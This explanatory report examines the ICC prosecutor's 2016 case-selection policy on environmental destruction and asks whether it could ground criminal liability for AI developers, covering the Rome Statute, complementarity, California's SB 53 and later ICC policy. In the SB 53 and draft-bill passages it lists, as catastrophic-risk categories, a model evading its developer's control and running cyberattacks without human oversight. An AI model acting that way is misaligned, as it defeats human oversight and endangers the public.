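# The International Criminal Court's 2016 policy on environmental destruction as a precedent for criminal liability of AI developers

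## What is the Court, and why is it brought into the debate about AI?

The International Criminal Court (the Court, or ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, defines those crimes and sets the limits of the Court's jurisdiction and the rules for deciding guilt. The Court can deal with events from 1 July 2002 onwards. In November 2026 it had 125 member states, called States Parties, and 18 judges, according to *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* by its president, Akane (2026). Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger deposited notices of withdrawal in June 2026 (Amnesty International, 2026). Such a notice normally takes effect a year later, and Burkina Faso's is due to do so on 24 June 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

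No AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases advanced models, has come before the Court, and the Rome Statute does not mention artificial intelligence. The Court comes into the debate about AI because of a policy document from September 2016, in which its prosecutors said they would pay particular attention to crimes involving environmental destruction, the illegal exploitation of natural resources and the seizure of land. Campaigners and reporters took this as a warning to business. People who want AI developers to be criminally liable for a catastrophe can point to the policy as a model, because a court best known for trying warlords turned its attention to harm done for profit and could perhaps do the same for a new industry.

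### The Court and its crimes

ICC's *The crimes*, an introduction on the Court's own website, describes the four crimes roughly as follows.

- Genocide is killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, with the specific intent to destroy the group in whole or in part.
- Crimes against humanity are serious acts such as murder, enslavement, torture or deportation that form part of a large-scale attack on civilians.
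- War crimes are grave breaches of the laws of war during an armed conflict, such as torturing prisoners, using child soldiers or deliberately attacking hospitals.
- Aggression is a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, integrity or independence of another state. The Court has had power over this crime only since 17 July 2018.

The Court can try someone for a terrible act like murder only if the act was part of something larger, such as an attack on a civilian population or a war. Otherwise, the murder is a matter for the local police. Lawyers call the surrounding circumstance the contextual element, and prosecutors have to prove it along with the act.

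The Court has four organs. The Presidency handles relations with states and assigns judges to their work, the judges sit in pre-trial, trial and appeals divisions, and the Registry runs everything from witness support to security. The fourth organ, the Office of the Prosecutor (the Prosecutor's Office), is independent of the rest. It examines situations, investigates, and prosecutes the individuals "allegedly most responsible", in the words of ICC's *Office of the Prosecutor*. The member states elect the judges and the Prosecutor and approve the budget. The Court has no police force, so it also depends on these states to arrest suspects, freeze assets and imprison those it convicts.

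The Court divides its work into situations and cases. A situation is a whole conflict or set of events, usually in one country. The Court can take up a situation if the crimes happened on the territory of a State Party, a national of a State Party committed them, the state concerned has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, or the United Nations Security Council refers it, as it did with Darfur and Libya. The rules for aggression are narrower. A case covers specific incidents and one or more named suspects within a situation. The fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a situation, and the prosecution of the militia leader Thomas Lubanga, whom the judges convicted in 2012 of recruiting and using child soldiers, was a case within it. The 2016 policy concerned the choice of cases.

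Before opening an investigation, the Prosecutor's Office must consider whether there is enough evidence of crimes within the Court's jurisdiction, whether those crimes are grave enough, whether national authorities are already dealing with them, and whether an investigation would serve the interests of justice. The Office judges gravity by the scale and nature of the crimes, how they were committed, and their impact. If prosecutors identify a suspect, they ask the judges for an arrest warrant or a summons. Three pre-trial judges then decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is normally 30 years, or life imprisonment in exceptional cases.

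The question about national authorities reflects the principle of complementarity, under which the Court acts only where states are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. A sham trial designed to protect a general or a collapsed justice system would not block the Court, but a genuine investigation would, even if it ended in an honest decision not to prosecute. Any plan to use the Court against a company's staff therefore has to start with what prosecutors in the relevant countries are doing.

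### Kinds of liability

People who discuss "holding AI companies accountable" often confuse several kinds of law that work quite differently. Suppose a terrorist group gets expert help with a pathogen from an AI model, and several hundred people die.

Criminal liability would mean that a public prosecutor charges someone at the developer with an offence. The prosecutor would have to prove what the accused did and, for most serious crimes, a mental element such as intent or knowledge. A conviction brings punishment and public condemnation but may not compensate the victims, although the ICC's judges can order reparations.

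Under civil liability, the survivors would sue the developer for compensation. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, an insurer can often pay, and some areas of law apply strict liability, which means the victims need not show that the defendant was careless. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply strict liability to developers of the most advanced models. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues that the law has always treated risks of this kind as abnormally dangerous, and that the public cannot rely on the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. Under such a law, a developer could do everything properly and still have to pay, but few people would want to imprison its engineers on the same basis.

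Regulation mostly applies before anyone has died. One example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the text of the law, which requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Developers of the largest models must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that breaks these rules faces civil penalties, which are paid to the public authorities rather than to victims and are not criminal convictions.

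The ICC can convict a president, but it does not judge states. If a government had released the pathogen, or had broken a treaty obligation by letting the release happen, other states could demand that it stop and make reparation for the damage. The International Court of Justice, a separate court also in The Hague, hears such disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction.

One event can trigger all of these, and being safe from one does not protect against the others. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, accepts a version of this in its June 2026 policy framework, which recommends that compliance with a future federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity under state law.

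The ICC can try only natural persons, meaning human beings, whereas many national courts can also convict companies. A company is a legal person, an organisation that the law treats as having its own rights and duties, so it can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant. A verdict against a mining company's chief executive is therefore not a verdict against the company. A newspaper report that "companies" could face trial in The Hague may be referring to their executives.

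The distinction is easy to overlook with the wrongdoing that the 2016 policy brought to mind, which might be called transnational environmental crime by a company. The term has no settled legal definition, but a workable one is criminal conduct by a company, or by people acting for it, that destroys the environment or unlawfully takes land or natural resources, where the company, the damage or the profits are spread over more than one country.

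The most immediate example in 2016 was Cambodia. A lawyer, Richard Rogers, had brought a complaint to the Court on behalf of ten Cambodians. It alleged, according to Vidal and Bowcott's Guardian report *ICC widens remit to include environmental destruction cases* (2016), that the country's ruling elite had grabbed land since 2002 and forcibly evicted up to 350,000 people. Global Witness had supplied some of the evidence, and in *Company executives could now be tried for land grabs and environmental destruction* (2016) it described business leaders working closely with the government while police, soldiers and courts helped with the evictions. The case fits the definition imperfectly because the businesses that Global Witness expected prosecutors to look at were in Cambodia, so the cross-border part would have to come from foreign investors and from buyers of what the land produced.

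### What counts as catastrophic harm

People use "AI catastrophe" for anything from a market crash to human extinction. American legislation offers something more definite. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the use of that model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done at least one of the following:

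- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that was already publicly available in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

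Anthropic used the same numbers in a draft federal bill that it took to members of Congress in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which relied on Politico's account of the leaked text. The draft lists fewer causes than California does, covering biological weapons, models escaping human control, and cyberattacks. It also requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, whereas California requires it to be foreseeable and material, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions on overriding state law. The dispute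 concerned who may stop a model and how, more than the thresholds.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the US bills it covered set the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's approach is broader and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The American version is more useful for asking about criminal liability because it is specific enough to test against the definition of a crime. In this report, catastrophic harm therefore means mass death or injury, or damage of $1 billion or more, from a single AI-related incident.

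These thresholds, however, come from regulatory laws, which set out when a developer owes duties to an agency or when an agency may step in. Crossing a threshold is not in itself an offence. The Rome Statute has no equivalent figure, since the Court's prosecutors and judges weigh gravity case by case.

### The argument from 2016

Supporters of treating the Court's environmental policy as a precedent for AI make their case in three steps.

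The argument begins with the claim that the Court gave priority to a harm that companies often cause. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy paper on case selection and prioritisation*, published on 15 September 2016, singled out crimes connected with environmental destruction, illegal exploitation of resources and illegal dispossession of land. Much of this harm is a by-product of business. Global Witness estimated that investors had leased, or were negotiating to lease, at least 38.9 million hectares in developing countries since 2000, an area about the size of Germany. It also counted more than three killings a week in 2015 of people defending their land. Mining was the most common source of conflict, followed by agribusiness, hydroelectric dams and logging. An article on OpenGlobalRights took the new priority as a sign that the Prosecutor had also accepted the moral argument that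 systematic crimes in the name of "development" can hurt their victims as badly as many wartime atrocities do.

The next step in the argument is that companies therefore became open to prosecution. The word "now" in the headline of the Global Witness press release implies that the law, or at least practice, had changed in this way. The group's director predicted that company bosses could soon stand trial beside war criminals and dictators. Rogers told Vidal and Bowcott that companies investing in certain places risked complicity in crimes against humanity. Both statements can be read narrowly, as about executives, or broadly, as about the companies themselves. The press release refers to executives, politicians and "other individuals", but the popular version of the story tends to mention only companies.

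The last step in the argument extends this result to AI. A developer, like a mining or palm oil company, is a private business that may impose enormous risks, mostly in peacetime, on people who never agreed to them, many in other countries. Its home government may be reluctant to act against an industry that it regards as a national asset. The losses could exceed what any victim or insurer can absorb. The Future of Life Institute uses this point to argue for civil liability, but the point also supports criminal liability, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages but its directors can still go to prison. On this argument, if the Court could bring polluters within its reach by announcing a priority, it could do the same with AI developers. Failing that, states could follow the pattern in a new treaty or in their own criminal codes, where some lawmakers have already proposed offences for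 AI developers.

Each step of the argument needs different evidence. The claim about priority depends on the wording of the 2016 paper and what prosecutors later did with it. Whether companies or their executives became prosecutable depends on the Rome Statute's rules about who can stand trial and for what. The comparison with AI depends on how a model might cause mass death, who inside a developer would have known, and whether the Court could take them into custody. The argument fails if any step fails, so the following sections test each one, starting with the text of the paper.

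## What did the 2016 policy paper change?

The 2016 policy paper changed how the Prosecutor's Office weighs crimes it could already prosecute. It could not add a crime to the Court's list or give the Court power over companies, because only the member states can amend the Rome Statute. Pereira (2020), in *After the ICC Office of the Prosecutor’s 2016 policy paper*, made the same point about ecocide, a proposed international crime of causing severe environmental damage.

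The Office wrote the paper to explain how it uses its discretion. In paragraph 2, it calls the paper an internal document that creates no legal rights and is open to revision. A farmer who had lost land to a plantation could not rely on it before the judges to demand a prosecution, nor could a suspect use it to get charges dismissed.

The paper also deals with only one part of the Office's work. The International Criminal Court's *ICC Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, publishes Policy on Situation Completion* (2021) groups the 2016 paper with two other policies on procedure. The 2013 policy covers preliminary examinations, in which prosecutors decide whether to open an investigation into a situation, and the 2021 policy covers when to end their work in a situation. The 2016 paper applies between these stages, once an investigation is open and prosecutors have to choose which incidents and suspects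 to pursue.

This limited what the paper could do for the Cambodian complaint, because the Office had not opened an investigation in Cambodia and so had no cases there to select. Global Witness had called the complaint a key test for the new policy, and Richard Rogers, the lawyer who filed it, was confident that the Prosecutor would soon take it forward. But Helen Brady, who chaired the group that drafted the paper, said in IPS's *Environmental Crimes Could Warrant International Criminal Court Prosecutions* (2016) that the complaint and the paper were "two completely separate things". She slightly overstated the separation, because prosecutors judge gravity in much the same way when deciding whether to investigate and when selecting cases, and the paper gave at least some indication of what they regarded as serious.

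### How prosecutors choose a case

The Office needs a selection procedure because it has far more potential cases than it can handle. Ambos's *Introductory Note to Office of the Prosecutor*, published in 2018 with a reprint of the policy paper, describes a Court so overloaded that it can bring only a selected number of suspects to justice. Under the paper, prosecutors keep a confidential Case Selection Document, which lists the potential cases in every open situation, and review it at least once a year. A case must meet the legal criteria and then the selection criteria, after which prosecutors decide its priority relative to other selected cases.

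The legal criteria (paragraphs 24 to 33) are the same tests that the Office applies before opening an investigation, except that prosecutors selecting a case apply them to a particular suspect and particular incidents. If a genuine national investigation of the same person for substantially the same conduct blocks the case, the Office can still share its evidence with the national authorities or turn to other suspects. These tests come from the Statute, so prosecutors had to apply them before 2016 and would still have to if the Office withdrew the paper.

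At the selection stage (paragraphs 34 to 46), the Office has more freedom. It looks at the gravity of the crimes, the suspect's degree of responsibility and the charges it might bring. Gravity counts most, and the Office may demand more of it here than the Statute does. The paper gives more detail on each of the four gravity factors:

- scale, such as the number of victims, the extent of the damage, and how far and how long the crimes went on;
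- nature, meaning the kind of offence, for example killing, rape or persecution;
- manner of commission, including the means the perpetrators used, any plan or abuse of power behind the crimes, and particular cruelty;
- impact, including the terror that the crimes left behind and the social, economic and environmental damage to the communities affected.

The Office looks for the people most responsible, who may not hold the highest rank. It may start with mid-level suspects and use the evidence to build a case against their superiors. It also tries to choose charges that give a representative picture of what happened to the victims.

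Prioritisation (paragraphs 47 to 52) determines which selected cases go ahead first. Prosecutors apply strategic and operational criteria, and neither set outranks the other. Under the strategic criteria, they compare the cases on the same factors used to select them, check whether the suspect or the suspect's group has already faced prosecution for another serious crime, and consider how a prosecution would affect victims and the prevention of further crimes. The operational criteria include the quality of the evidence, the help states will give, the safety of witnesses and investigators, and the chance of getting the suspect to The Hague.

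### Where the environment comes in

The environmental wording that attracted so much attention appears in two of the gravity factors. In paragraph 40, on the manner of commission, the Office lists crimes committed by destroying the environment or resulting in its destruction. In paragraph 41, on impact, it mentions environmental damage to communities and promises "particular consideration" for "Rome Statute crimes" that are committed through, or result in, environmental destruction, illegal exploitation of natural resources or unlawful taking of land.

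The words "Rome Statute crimes" limit that sentence to the Court's four crimes. Prosecutors must first identify one of these crimes. They can then ask whether the perpetrators committed it by destroying a forest or taking land, and count this towards its gravity.

The 2013 paper on preliminary examinations had already listed environmental damage to communities, as IPS noted. PILPG (2024), a non-profit law firm, cited both papers as confirming that such damage bears on gravity. The 2016 paper went further by promising particular consideration and by naming land and natural resources. This changed the emphasis, but less than readers unfamiliar with the 2013 paper would probably assume.

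In paragraph 46 of the 2016 paper, the Office promised "particular attention" to crimes that prosecutors have traditionally neglected, such as sexual violence and crimes against children, and to attacks on cultural sites, humanitarian workers and peacekeepers. The list did not include environmental damage. In a note, the Office said it aimed to write a separate policy on each of the listed priorities. Environmental damage did not get its own policy until December 2025, and the International Criminal Court's *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage through the Rome Statute* (2025) is, as its title suggests, still tied to the crimes in the Statute.

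The phrase "particular consideration" does not seem to give crimes involving environmental destruction priority over other crimes. The weight of each criterion depends on the facts of the case, and the criteria for prioritisation do not mention the environment. Environmental destruction can affect the order of cases only indirectly, when prosecutors compare their gravity. A well-documented massacre with a suspect in custody could easily come before a land seizure with a suspect in hiding. Mistura, however, in *Is There Space for Environmental Crimes Under International Criminal Law?*, a 2018 article in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, read the phrase as a strong commitment, under which a crime involving environmental destruction should take precedence over one without it.

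Two other paragraphs matter to anyone hoping for prosecutions of companies. Under paragraph 7, the Office will try, on request, to help national authorities with serious crimes under their own law, such as land grabbing, financial crimes, arms trafficking and the destruction of the environment. Listing these offences does not bring them within the Court's own jurisdiction, so they remain matters for national courts. The help could still be valuable, since investigators in The Hague may hold bank records or witness statements that a national prosecutor lacks.

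In paragraph 42, the Office says it will start with the crimes to identify the organisations, including their structures, and the individuals who seem responsible. A company might well be one of these organisations. Investigators could map its departments and find out who approved a payment to a militia, but they could then charge only individuals, because Article 25 of the Statute limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons.

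### The same eviction, with and without an international crime

Suppose a rubber company obtains a concession in a country that is a member of the Court. Police and company guards force 60 families out of their homes, burn the houses and clear the forest the families depended on.

In one version, a corrupt local governor arranged the eviction in return for a bribe, and nothing like it has happened elsewhere. The governor, the guards and the company's manager may all have committed crimes under national law, including assault, arson and bribery. The Court cannot try any of them, because the eviction was not part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The case fails on the legal criteria, so prosecutors never reach the paragraphs about the environment. They can only offer help under paragraph 7, if the national authorities ask.

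Now suppose that the eviction was one of several hundred. Ministers had decided to clear the region for plantations, and security forces drove tens of thousands of people from land where they lawfully lived. The 60 families are treated no differently, but their eviction may now form part of the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. Prosecutors would still have to prove that each accused knew about the wider attack, but not that there was a war or that soldiers dragged every family away. Mistura pointed out that threats and abuse of power can also make a transfer forcible, and that someone might commit the crime by dumping toxic waste until people had to leave.

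This second case could pass the legal criteria, and the paper would then affect its priority. The loss of the forest and the seizure of the land would add to its gravity, so prosecutors might rank it above a case with a similar number of displaced people who could go home afterwards. Its priority would still depend on the evidence and on whether anyone could arrest the ministers.

The date of the eviction hardly matters, because prosecutors could have charged the ministers with forcible transfer in 2010, six years before the paper. Reinhold Gallmetzer, who also worked on the text, told Vidal and Bowcott that forcible transfer "can already be a crime against humanity" and that the Office could include cases in which people committed it through land-grabbing. Rogers also said that the paper would not make land-grabbing itself a crime.

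The 2016 policy paper changed how the Office of the Prosecutor chooses among cases when there are too many to pursue. It did not change the court's jurisdiction, which is its legal power to try a case. Similarly, a police chief who promises a crackdown on bicycle theft does not change the definition of theft. A similar policy on harm from AI could move some cases up the list, but only cases that already involved one of the four crimes the court can try.

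The forest itself has very little protection in either version of the example. Its destruction counts because people lived off it. Mistura found only one provision in the Statute that protects the environment for its own sake, a war crime in Article 8. It applies to someone who intentionally launches an attack knowing that it will cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must also be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Neither the Statute nor the Court's supplementary Elements of Crimes defines "widespread", "long-term" or "severe". Most writers think Iraq's destruction of more than 700 Kuwaiti oil wells during the Gulf War would meet the test, but some doubt it. Because the provision covers only war crimes, it does not apply to a company that ruins a river in peacetime.

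### The headlines and the corrections

Press coverage blurred the difference between priority and jurisdiction from the first day. The Guardian's headline was that the Court "widens remit", although Vidal and Bowcott explained further down that it was not formally extending its jurisdiction. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *International court to prosecute environmental crimes in major shift* (2016) also blurred the two, although its text included a reassurance that environmental harm would count only in cases within the existing remit. Global Diligence, the law firm where Rogers was a partner, gave that reassurance even though its lawyers had the most to gain from a wider remit.

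*ICC to focus on environmental crimes* (2016), from the legal news service JURIST, made a more basic mistake. It reported that the Court would itself begin prosecuting the offences listed in paragraph 7 of the policy paper, which include arms trafficking, terrorism and financial crimes. The Office had only offered to help states prosecute them.

On the day the policy paper came out, Bernaz (2016) wrote in *International Criminal Court to Pay More Attention to Business and Human Rights* that the Court's subject-matter jurisdiction had not changed. Mistura later called the enthusiasm in the press "misplaced", partly because "environmental crime" has no agreed meaning in international law. Treaties on matters such as the trade in endangered species generally leave each state to punish offenders under its own law. These crimes are often serious, but the Court's prosecutor cannot charge anyone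 with them.

Cusato (2017), in *Beyond Symbolism*, was more sympathetic to what she called the Office's "green shift", but argued that its significance depends on the obstacles it faces. Other scholars had already written about the narrow definitions of the crimes, but Cusato thought that factual and structural difficulties mattered more and had received too little attention. That seems right for companies in particular. A prosecutor may have a sound legal theory about evictions from a plantation and still be unable to show what a director in another country knew about them.

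### When low priority means no case

Ambos had a different complaint, which applies to the whole procedure. The Office says in the paper that it aims to prosecute every case it selects, and that a low-priority case stays on the list until circumstances permit. Ambos doubted this was realistic. He argued that because the Office's resources are so limited, leaving a case without priority "effectively entails deselection", which makes prioritisation a second filter.

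Human Rights Watch had given much the same warning in its comments on a draft of the paper, and explained how it could happen. Delay can make a case harder to prove. If the Office prosecutes one group first, other people may lose their reasons to cooperate, and victims who feel ignored may no longer want to testify. The criteria could even show perpetrators how to keep their cases at the bottom of the list, for example by making witnesses hard to protect. Human Rights Watch also thought the Office's planning assumption of six active cases a year was far too low.

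The Court's record at the time supports the critics. According to *ICC prosecutors signal new focus on environmental crimes*, an Associated Press report published by iNFOnews, the Court had completed four trials in 14 years, with three convictions and one acquittal. At that pace, a case that prosecutors put off for a few years might never come to trial. The environmental wording can help a case at the selection stage, but the practical criteria applied afterwards may well count against it. Ambos thought practical considerations would dominate. A case about company finances in several countries, for example, needs a great deal of foreign cooperation.

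Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the environmental wording had made any difference. The Case Selection Document is secret, so nobody outside the Office would know if a land-grabbing case moved from tenth place to fifth and then stalled. The Office promises to explain its choice of a case only after a suspect has been arrested or has appeared voluntarily. In *The Selection of the “Worst of the Worst”* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), Natali Gbele and Salman Khan criticised the Office for giving no examples of how it had applied its criteria to real decisions.

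### The value of a signal

The best argument for the paper is that it showed what the Court's prosecutors consider serious. Prosecutors who think of international crimes as massacres by soldiers may overlook a crime against humanity that begins with a land concession. Bernaz expected that acts the Court had once treated as irrelevant might now help establish crimes against humanity. Investigators would have to ask for land registers and company accounts as well as military orders, but the law would not have to change.

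In *Can the ICC Combat the Illegal Exploitation of Resources*, Schmid (2017) accepted that the paper did not expand international criminal law, but thought it sent "an important signal" to national prosecutors about the environmental and economic side of international crimes. Schmid also rejected the idea that prosecutions of this kind would be more symbolic than others, since forcible transfer is just as much a crime when the motive is profit. The signal to national prosecutors is a stronger argument for the paper's importance than the one in the headlines, because these prosecutors can also use their own laws on fraud, pollution and corruption, and in many countries they can charge the company.

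Rogers also told IPS that people who grab land are "far more likely to change their behavior than regular war criminals", because they tend to be ministers and businessmen with reputations to protect. There is some evidence that the message reached the people who advise such businessmen. Within two months, the commercial law firm Herbert Smith Freehills had warned companies in a published note that any association with an investigation by the Court could be devastating for their reputations.

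The same note, Herbert Smith Freehills' *International Criminal Court to prosecute business and human rights* (2016), was much less alarming about the risk of a trial. The firm's lawyers wrote that the chance of an executive being prosecuted at the Court "seems remote", and they thought civil or criminal claims in national courts were more likely. An executive who read past the title would have had good reason to worry about bad publicity and lawsuits at home, but little reason to fear a trial in The Hague.

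## Has the environmental priority led to prosecutions?

The law firm's forecast has been right so far. In the ten years after the 2016 policy paper, the Prosecutor's Office appears to have brought no public case against a business leader over environmental destruction, resource exploitation or land-grabbing. The Court keeps some arrest warrants secret, so one could exist for such a case. The public charges closest to the subject are all against politicians and military commanders, and the best-known complaints about business people have not led to charges at the Court.

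### The Cambodian complaint

Under Article 15 of the Rome Statute, anyone can send the Prosecutor information about suspected crimes. Such a submission, called a communication, does not oblige the Prosecutor to open an investigation. Rogers (2015), in *Testimony of Richard J Rogers*, told a subcommittee of the US Congress that the Cambodian communication went to the Prosecutor on 7 October 2014, almost two years before the policy paper.

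The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) backed the filing. According to FIDH's *Cambodia*, the filing accuses senior members of the government, its security forces and government-connected business leaders of attacking the civilian population to enrich themselves and stay in power. The alleged crimes include murder, illegal imprisonment, persecution and forcible transfer. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodian villagers’ intl criminal court complaint re land grabbing*, the government denied the allegations, called them politically charged and said it had already resolved the land problem.

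Estimates of the number of victims vary, partly because they count different things. In 2014 FIDH put the number of people "adversely affected" since about 2000 at 770,000, and said that the authorities had forcibly transferred more than 145,000 people from the capital, Phnom Penh, alone. A 2015 announcement of a supplementary filing, also titled *Cambodia*, added 60,000 victims since January 2014. According to Inside Climate News' *Lands Grabs and Other Destructive Environmental Practices in Cambodia*, by 2021 the campaigners put the number of people affected at 830,000 or more, which is the sum of the two earlier figures. The Guardian's figure of up to 350,000 covered only evictions. A count of evictions is closer to what a prosecutor would need, because a farmer who loses a field but stays in the village has not suffered forcible transfer.

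The legal theory is forcible transfer, the crime against humanity of driving people out, without grounds permitted by international law, from an area where they are lawfully present. Prosecutors would have to prove that there was a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and that it followed a state's or an organisation's policy. Pereira thought the evictions would probably count as a widespread or systematic attack if the communication describes them accurately.

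Pereira cites a commentator who saw the policy requirement as a problem because the interests of foreign investors drove Cambodia's economic programme. This objection seems weak, since a government that clears land to please investors still has a policy of clearing land. The Khmer Rouge tribunal also held in 2014 that economic policy does not justify forced transfer under international law.

More than five years after the filing, the Office had not opened a preliminary examination. Mongabay's *What other country would do this to its people* (2021) reports that in December 2020 the Office listed Cambodia among the communications that deserved further analysis and promised to reply to the senders in 2021. The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, said in February 2021 that a decision would come soon. In March, FIDH's open letter *Supporting the Cambodian Land Grabbing Case* (2021) argued that pursuing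 the case would make politicians and business people rethink practices that cause mass harm. Bensouda's term ended that June, apparently without a public decision.

The 2016 paper did not strictly apply to Cambodia, but the complaint offered a plausible legal theory, concerned a member state and alleged a large number of victims. It was therefore a good test of whether the new emphasis would influence the Office's decisions about where to investigate.

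### Brazil and Colombia

In October 2021 the Austrian group AllRise asked the Prosecutor to investigate Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, and other officials over the destruction of the Amazon. It argued that their policies amounted to a crime against humanity, both through attacks on people who lived in or defended the forest and through effects on the world's climate. The climate theory goes well beyond the Cambodian one, because prosecutors would have to connect a government's decisions to deaths from heat in other countries. *Inputs on the public consultation of the OTP*, a 2024 submission from Utrecht University, complained that the promise of the 2016 policy had soon faded and that the Office had taken up neither the Brazilian nor the Cambodian communication.

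The communication on Colombia was aimed much more directly at a company's staff. In May 2017 FIDH, a Colombian lawyers' collective and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked the Office to examine the role of executives at Chiquita, the American banana company. Chiquita had pleaded guilty in a US court in 2007 to paying a Colombian paramilitary group. The organisations gave the Office a sealed list of 14 executives, officers and board members. The allegation was that they had helped to finance murder and other crimes, which had little to do with the environment. But the case was a good test of whether the Office would pursue business people.

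It also had an advantage over the Cambodian communication, because the Office was already conducting a preliminary examination of Colombia. But in October 2021 the Office closed that examination after concluding that the Colombian authorities were dealing with the country's crimes themselves, and it brought no charges against anyone from Chiquita. This is how complementarity should work if the national proceedings are genuine, but it means that even a detailed file on named executives may go back to national prosecutors.

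### Had practice changed?

Pereira reviewed the first three and a half years after the policy paper and found no considerable shift in how the Office and the judges dealt with environmental damage, illegal exploitation of resources and land-grabbing. The evidence included the Court's 2019 judgment convicting Bosco Ntaganda, a commander in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on 18 counts. The judges found that his group had agreed to let private companies exploit natural resources in its territory in return for payment. Prosecutors had not charged him with pillaging those resources, and the companies appeared in the judgment only as background.

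Some of this evidence is weak because it concerns decisions made before the 2016 policy paper. The judges had confirmed the charges against Ntaganda in 2014, so the paper could not have influenced the original choice of case. Pereira also discusses a communication about oil pollution by Texaco, later part of Chevron, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Prosecutor rejected it in April 2015, partly because the events had happened before the Court's jurisdiction began in 2002. The lack of new cases is stronger evidence for Pereira's conclusion, but outsiders see only part of the Office's work because it keeps communications private. The public usually hears of them only if the senders announce them.

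Later charges have not changed this much. The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation in Washington, points to four arrest warrants for senior Russian figures, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over attacks on Ukraine's electricity network. The warrants' text is secret, so the institute says it is unclear whether they mention environmental damage. In an older case, against Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the contamination of water pumps in Darfur had furthered a policy of genocide. But that warrant was issued in 2010, six years before the policy paper, and the case has never reached trial.

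The Court has not publicly charged anyone with the war crime of causing excessive environmental damage, which Article 8(2)(b)(iv) prohibits to protect nature for its own sake. According to the Court's announcements, the Russian warrants cite this article, but for excessive harm to civilians and civilian objects, which it also prohibits.

### The 2025 environmental policy

The Office returned to the subject on 4 December 2025, when it published its *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage Through the Rome Statute* after two rounds of public consultation. The 2016 paper had only a few lines on the environment, while the new policy explains how environmental damage could be relevant to each of the Court's crimes.

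Environmental damage can feature in a case in three ways. It can be the crime itself, but only under Article 8(2)(b)(iv). It can be the means of committing another crime, for example if soldiers poison wells to drive villagers away. Or it can be the result of a crime, as when an invading army pollutes rivers and fields. According to a December 2024 draft, quoted in a commentary by Sarliève and Martini (2025), damage used as a means helps to prove the crime, while damage that results from a crime is context, which bears on the gravity of the case, its priority, the sentence and reparations for victims. Sarliève and Martini thought the draft left it unclear how prosecutors should apply these categories.

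The distinction could decide a case. If prosecutors say that poisoned water forced people to leave, they have to prove the poisoning and its effect, and the charge may fail if the scientific evidence is too weak. If soldiers drove people out at gunpoint and also burned the forest, a dispute about the forest would affect the sentence more than the verdict.

Millar (2025), in *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?*, gives probably the most useful account of how the policy treats each crime:

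- For genocide, ruining a group's water, food or sanitation can count as imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group. Prosecutors still have to prove the specific intent to destroy it.
- For crimes against humanity, toxic contamination or the collapse of an ecosystem can contribute to forcible transfer, persecution or extermination, including in peacetime.
- For war crimes, pollution can be a way of destroying an enemy's property or displacing civilians. This matters most in civil wars, where Article 8(2)(b)(iv) does not apply.
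- For aggression, the extent of the damage, and whether nature can recover, can help show that an attack was a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter.

According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the Office acknowledges in the policy that it cannot charge a corporation, but says it can prosecute individual corporate officers if the Court has jurisdiction over the place of the crime or the officer's nationality. Stop Ecocide's *Historic ICC Policy Puts Ecological Harm at the Centre* summarises this as possible liability for senior individuals whose decisions result in serious environmental damage, but omits the essential condition that the decision must also make the officer responsible for one of the Court's four crimes.

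Even where there is such a crime, it is difficult to connect it to head office. A board may approve a target for new plantations, a regional manager may hire a security contractor, and the contractor may burn down a village. Sarliève and Martini note in *From Policy to Practice* that international criminal law has no established standards for attributing environmental harm to particular corporate decisions and no tested methods for proving criminal intent in such cases.

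The policy's approach to evidence is more promising. It commits the Office to working with toxicologists, climate scientists and public health experts, and to using satellite images, field surveys, local and Indigenous knowledge and supply-chain analysis. Supply-chain analysis could help investigators trace gold from a militia-controlled mine to a foreign buyer, a kind of link that got little attention in the Ntaganda case. The Office also intends to use open-source material and documentation from civil society, particularly where its investigators cannot reach the site.

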